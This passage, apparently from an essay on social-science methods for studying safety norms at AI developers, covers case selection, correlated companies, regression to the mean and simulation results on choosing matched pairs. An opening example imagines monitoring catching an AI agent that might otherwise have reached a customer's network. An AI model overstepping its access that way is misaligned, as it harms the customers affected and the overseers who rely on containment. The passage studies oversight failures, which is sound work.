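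March and colleagues also worried about how organisations balance agreeing on what happened with getting it right. This is especially difficult with near misses. When a pilot avoids a collision at the last moment, one can conclude that flying is dangerous or that pilots are good at avoiding collisions. At an AI developer, "our monitoring caught it" might become the accepted story of an incident because it lets everyone return to work. A researcher could ask staff what would have happened if the alert had arrived an hour later. If one engineer says that a colleague would have noticed anyway, and another says that the agent would have reached a customer's network, the researcher has found a disagreement to investigate that was missing from the accepted story.

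More detailed accounts help a researcher understand how failures happen, but they don't increase the number of decisions she has to study. Even if she knew everything about those 20 decisions without a failure, she couldn't rule out a failure rate of 14 percent.

### Ten companies are fewer than ten tests

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in more than 300 societies. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have copied their customs from each other or inherited them from a common source, so Tylor might have counted the same evidence several times. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, and it is probably severe among AI developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and another developer, Google, has invested in it. Researchers move between the companies, read each other's papers and consult some of the same outside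 evaluators.

If the outcomes at n companies have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they contain about as much information about the average company as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten companies and an invented correlation of 0.3, this is about 2.7. Finding more companies would barely help, because even 100 of them would be worth only about 3.3.

Companies also react to the same events. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic and the delay of Meta's Muse model could each be a success for safety norms, but it would be a mistake to count them as three independent successes. All three companies may have been responding to the same frightening events that summer, and Anthropic and Meta could see what had happened to OpenAI.

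A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing developers with few connections, such as one in California and one in China, although these differ in many other ways. She can also compare how several companies react to the same news. If it reaches them all in the same week, differences in their reactions can't be due to differences in the news. She could compare how many days each took to review its own tests, and whether staff or managers asked for the review.

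AI developers change quickly, which further limits the evidence. OpenAI has grown more than tenfold since late 2023, so a study of its norms at that time describes almost a different organisation. Norms can also change within weeks, as Korbak thinks they did after OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues. Findings about an AI developer should therefore include the date they describe. A researcher who spends six months at one company and then six months at another can't easily distinguish differences between the companies from changes across the industry. Alternating between them every few weeks would help, if both companies agreed.

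### Choosing cases to compare

A researcher who can study several cases might choose diverse ones, which Seawright and Gerring define as two or more cases that cover the full range of a cause, an outcome or the relationship between them. She might pick one developer with strong safety norms, one with weak norms and one in between. This protects her from assuming that every company is like OpenAI. But diverse cases don't show how common each kind is. If seven of nine developers had weak norms, a sample with one of each kind would make the industry look much better than it is.

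Researchers can make a sharper comparison with a matched pair, two developers that differ in their norms but are otherwise as alike as possible. Gisselquist (2014), in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, points out that most advice on choosing pairs assumes that researchers already know the whole population. When they don't, they often choose cases for practical reasons and work out afterwards what kind of pair they have, which may be an uninformative one. Nobody can tell which difference mattered if the two developers differ in norms, funding, size and outcome, and there is no difference to explain if they are alike in all of these.

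Teams within a single company might be easier to match than companies, because they share a chief executive, a pay scale and a safety policy. However, they also talk to each other. If engineers on the team with strong norms persuade the other team to halt a test, the researcher will find no difference between the teams even though the norms worked.

A researcher could also compare one developer before and after a change. This largely controls for things that change slowly, such as the company's founders and location. The main danger is choosing the dates badly. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that countries learn to control inflation after competing groups realise that their struggle is futile. His study of Chile ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 percent in 1960 and then risen to 10 percent. Geddes extended the series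 to 1972 and found no sign that Chile had learned a lasting lesson. The two years of lower inflation probably owed more to the policies of a conservative president who had won with 31 percent of the vote.

Companies tend to introduce reforms just after something has gone wrong, which can make the reforms look effective when they aren't. Suppose about half of the warnings at a developer normally reach someone who can stop the work, but the share varies by chance from month to month. One month it falls to 30 percent, and managers start a campaign to encourage people to speak up. The share will probably return to about 50 percent the next month even if everyone ignores the campaign. A researcher therefore needs data from many months before and after the campaign, and preferably a comparison group. If the share rises from 50 to 65 percent at this developer and from 52 to 62 percent at a similar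 one without a campaign, her best estimate of the campaign's effect is 5 points rather than 15.

Random sampling works well for choosing among thousands of decisions at one company, although it works badly for choosing a handful of companies, as Seawright and Gerring's simulation showed. Suppose a developer's monitors raise 2,000 alerts in a year, and the researcher draws 100 at random, so that nobody's opinion about which alerts are interesting affects the selection. If staff reported 30 of the 100 to someone with the power to stop the test, she can estimate that they reported 30 percent of all the alerts, give or take about 9 points.

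A random sample may miss the decisions that matter most. If only 20 of the 2,000 alerts concerned serious danger, a sample of 100 would contain one of them on average. The researcher could instead examine all 20 and draw 80 of the others at random, then weight each group by its share of the 2,000 alerts when she estimates the overall rate. She would have to classify the alerts by what staff knew when each one arrived, because using what happened later would mean selecting on the outcome again. However well she samples, her result would apply only to that one company.

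### Two simulations that seem to disagree

Researchers have also used simulations to find out which selection rules work best. They create a population in which they know the true effect of a cause, use each rule to pick cases from it, and check how close the resulting estimates come to that effect.

Herron and Quinn (2016), in *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, compared nine rules for choosing cases. Simple random sampling, diverse cases and influential cases (those with a large effect on a statistical model's estimates) generally did best. For a researcher who can study only one or two cases, the very simple rule of sorting all the cases into a two-by-two table and drawing from the largest cell was competitive with more complicated rules. For example, suppose 100 teams divide as follows:

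| Invented example | Halted the test | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Strong norms | 35 | 15 |
| Weak norms | 25 | 25 |

She would then study a team with strong norms that halted its test.

Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, reached a very different conclusion about random sampling. In their simulations, an outcome depends on a cause of interest, one other factor and random error. A rule picks two cases, and the researcher estimates the effect by dividing the difference in their outcomes by the difference in the cause. The true effect is 1. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared miss) for six of their 11 rules over 1,000 simulated populations in which the cause and the other factor are unrelated.

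| Rule for choosing two cases | Error when choosing from 20 | Error when choosing from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.1 | 17.3 |
| Largest difference in the outcome | 65.1 | 12.8 |
| Smallest difference in the other factor | 23.4 | 6.9 |
| Largest difference in the cause | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Large difference in the cause, small difference in the other factor | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| The same, plus a large difference in the outcome | 2.9 | 1.6 |

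The best rules select cases that differ greatly in the cause and little in the other factor. More elaborate ways of combining these two criteria made almost no difference. Considering the outcome made a good rule about four or five times worse, so Plümper and colleagues advise researchers testing a causal claim to ignore the outcome when choosing cases. They don't extend this advice to studies meant to generate new ideas.

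The very large errors in the table exaggerate how bad the other rules usually are. Two random cases sometimes have almost the same value on the cause, and dividing by such a small difference gives an absurd estimate. A few of these pairs dominate the average, which is probably why the figure for random choice got worse when there were more cases to choose from. But random pairs are poor even without these extreme estimates. On the simulation's assumptions, about a third of them would suggest the opposite of the cause's real effect, compared with less than 1 percent of pairs chosen by the best rule from 100 cases.

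Plümper and colleagues think their results are consistent with Herron and Quinn's, because random sampling becomes useful only when a researcher studies more than two cases. The two simulations also differ in what the researcher can learn from a single case. *Case Selection* explains that Herron and Quinn assume she can tell whether the cause produced the outcome in that case. She would know, for example, that a team halted its test because of its norms and would otherwise have carried on. If so, each random case is a fair sample of the cause's effects, and she only needs to average them. In Plümper and colleagues' simulation, she learns nothing about causes from inside a case and relies entirely on comparing two cases.

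Someone who studies safety norms usually has some evidence from messages and interviews about why a team halted, but not certainty. The better that evidence is, the more attractive random or diverse cases become. If she has only public scores and outcomes, she should look for otherwise similar companies with very different norms.

Plümper and colleagues found that their best rules for choosing cases became about half as accurate when the outcome was recorded only as yes or no. A researcher should therefore record how many hours passed before staff stopped a test, or what share of warnings they passed on, not just whether they stopped. The error of the best simple rule roughly doubled, from 0.36 to 0.71, when the correlation between the cause being studied and a second factor rose to 0.9. This is a serious problem if the developers with the strongest norms also have the most money, because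 no pair of developers will then separate the effect of norms from the effect of money.

### Data that outsiders do not have

Herron and Quinn's simulations use populations of 10,000 cases, and Plümper and colleagues' use 20 to 100. In both, the researcher knows the relevant facts about every case before choosing any. Outsiders have about nine developers to choose from and don't know how strong the safety norms are at any of them, so they can't find the pair with the largest difference in norms or fill in a two-by-two table.

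Even perfect knowledge would be less useful with so few companies. Extending Plümper and colleagues' calculation to nine cases shows that choosing cases only for the largest difference in the cause gives a typical error of about 0.75, which is large compared with a true effect of 1.

A researcher might use a substitute for norm strength, such as the scores graders gave to companies' published safety frameworks. Suppose these scores correlate at 0.3 with the real strength of norms, which may be optimistic. If she picks the highest and lowest scorers of nine companies, their scores will typically be about three standard deviations apart. On average, the highest-scoring company's norms will be stronger by less than one standard deviation, and the lowest-scoring company could easily have the stronger norms.

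The case studies would still be needed even with better data on the whole industry. Hertog, who also used simulations, warns that statistical analysis of many cases can't reliably show what caused the outcome in any one of them. For example, a strong average link between norms and halted tests would not show why a particular team halted its test.

If Mistral refuses a researcher access but OpenAI lets her in, she might still learn something about Mistral by studying OpenAI, provided she has good reason to think that warnings travel through the two companies in similar ways. *Case Selection* includes an example with two cases in which another fact about the first case reduces uncertainty about the second more than another fact about the second itself. The gain is tiny, and it depends on assuming that the same process operates in both cases.

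She can also collect a little information about every company before choosing where to spend a year. For example, she could ask three former employees of each of the nine developers what happened the last time someone on their team wanted to stop a test. Some people would refuse to talk, and twenty-seven short interviews would be a weak basis for ranking the companies. But before committing to a company, she might learn that two she had assumed were alike handle warnings quite differently.
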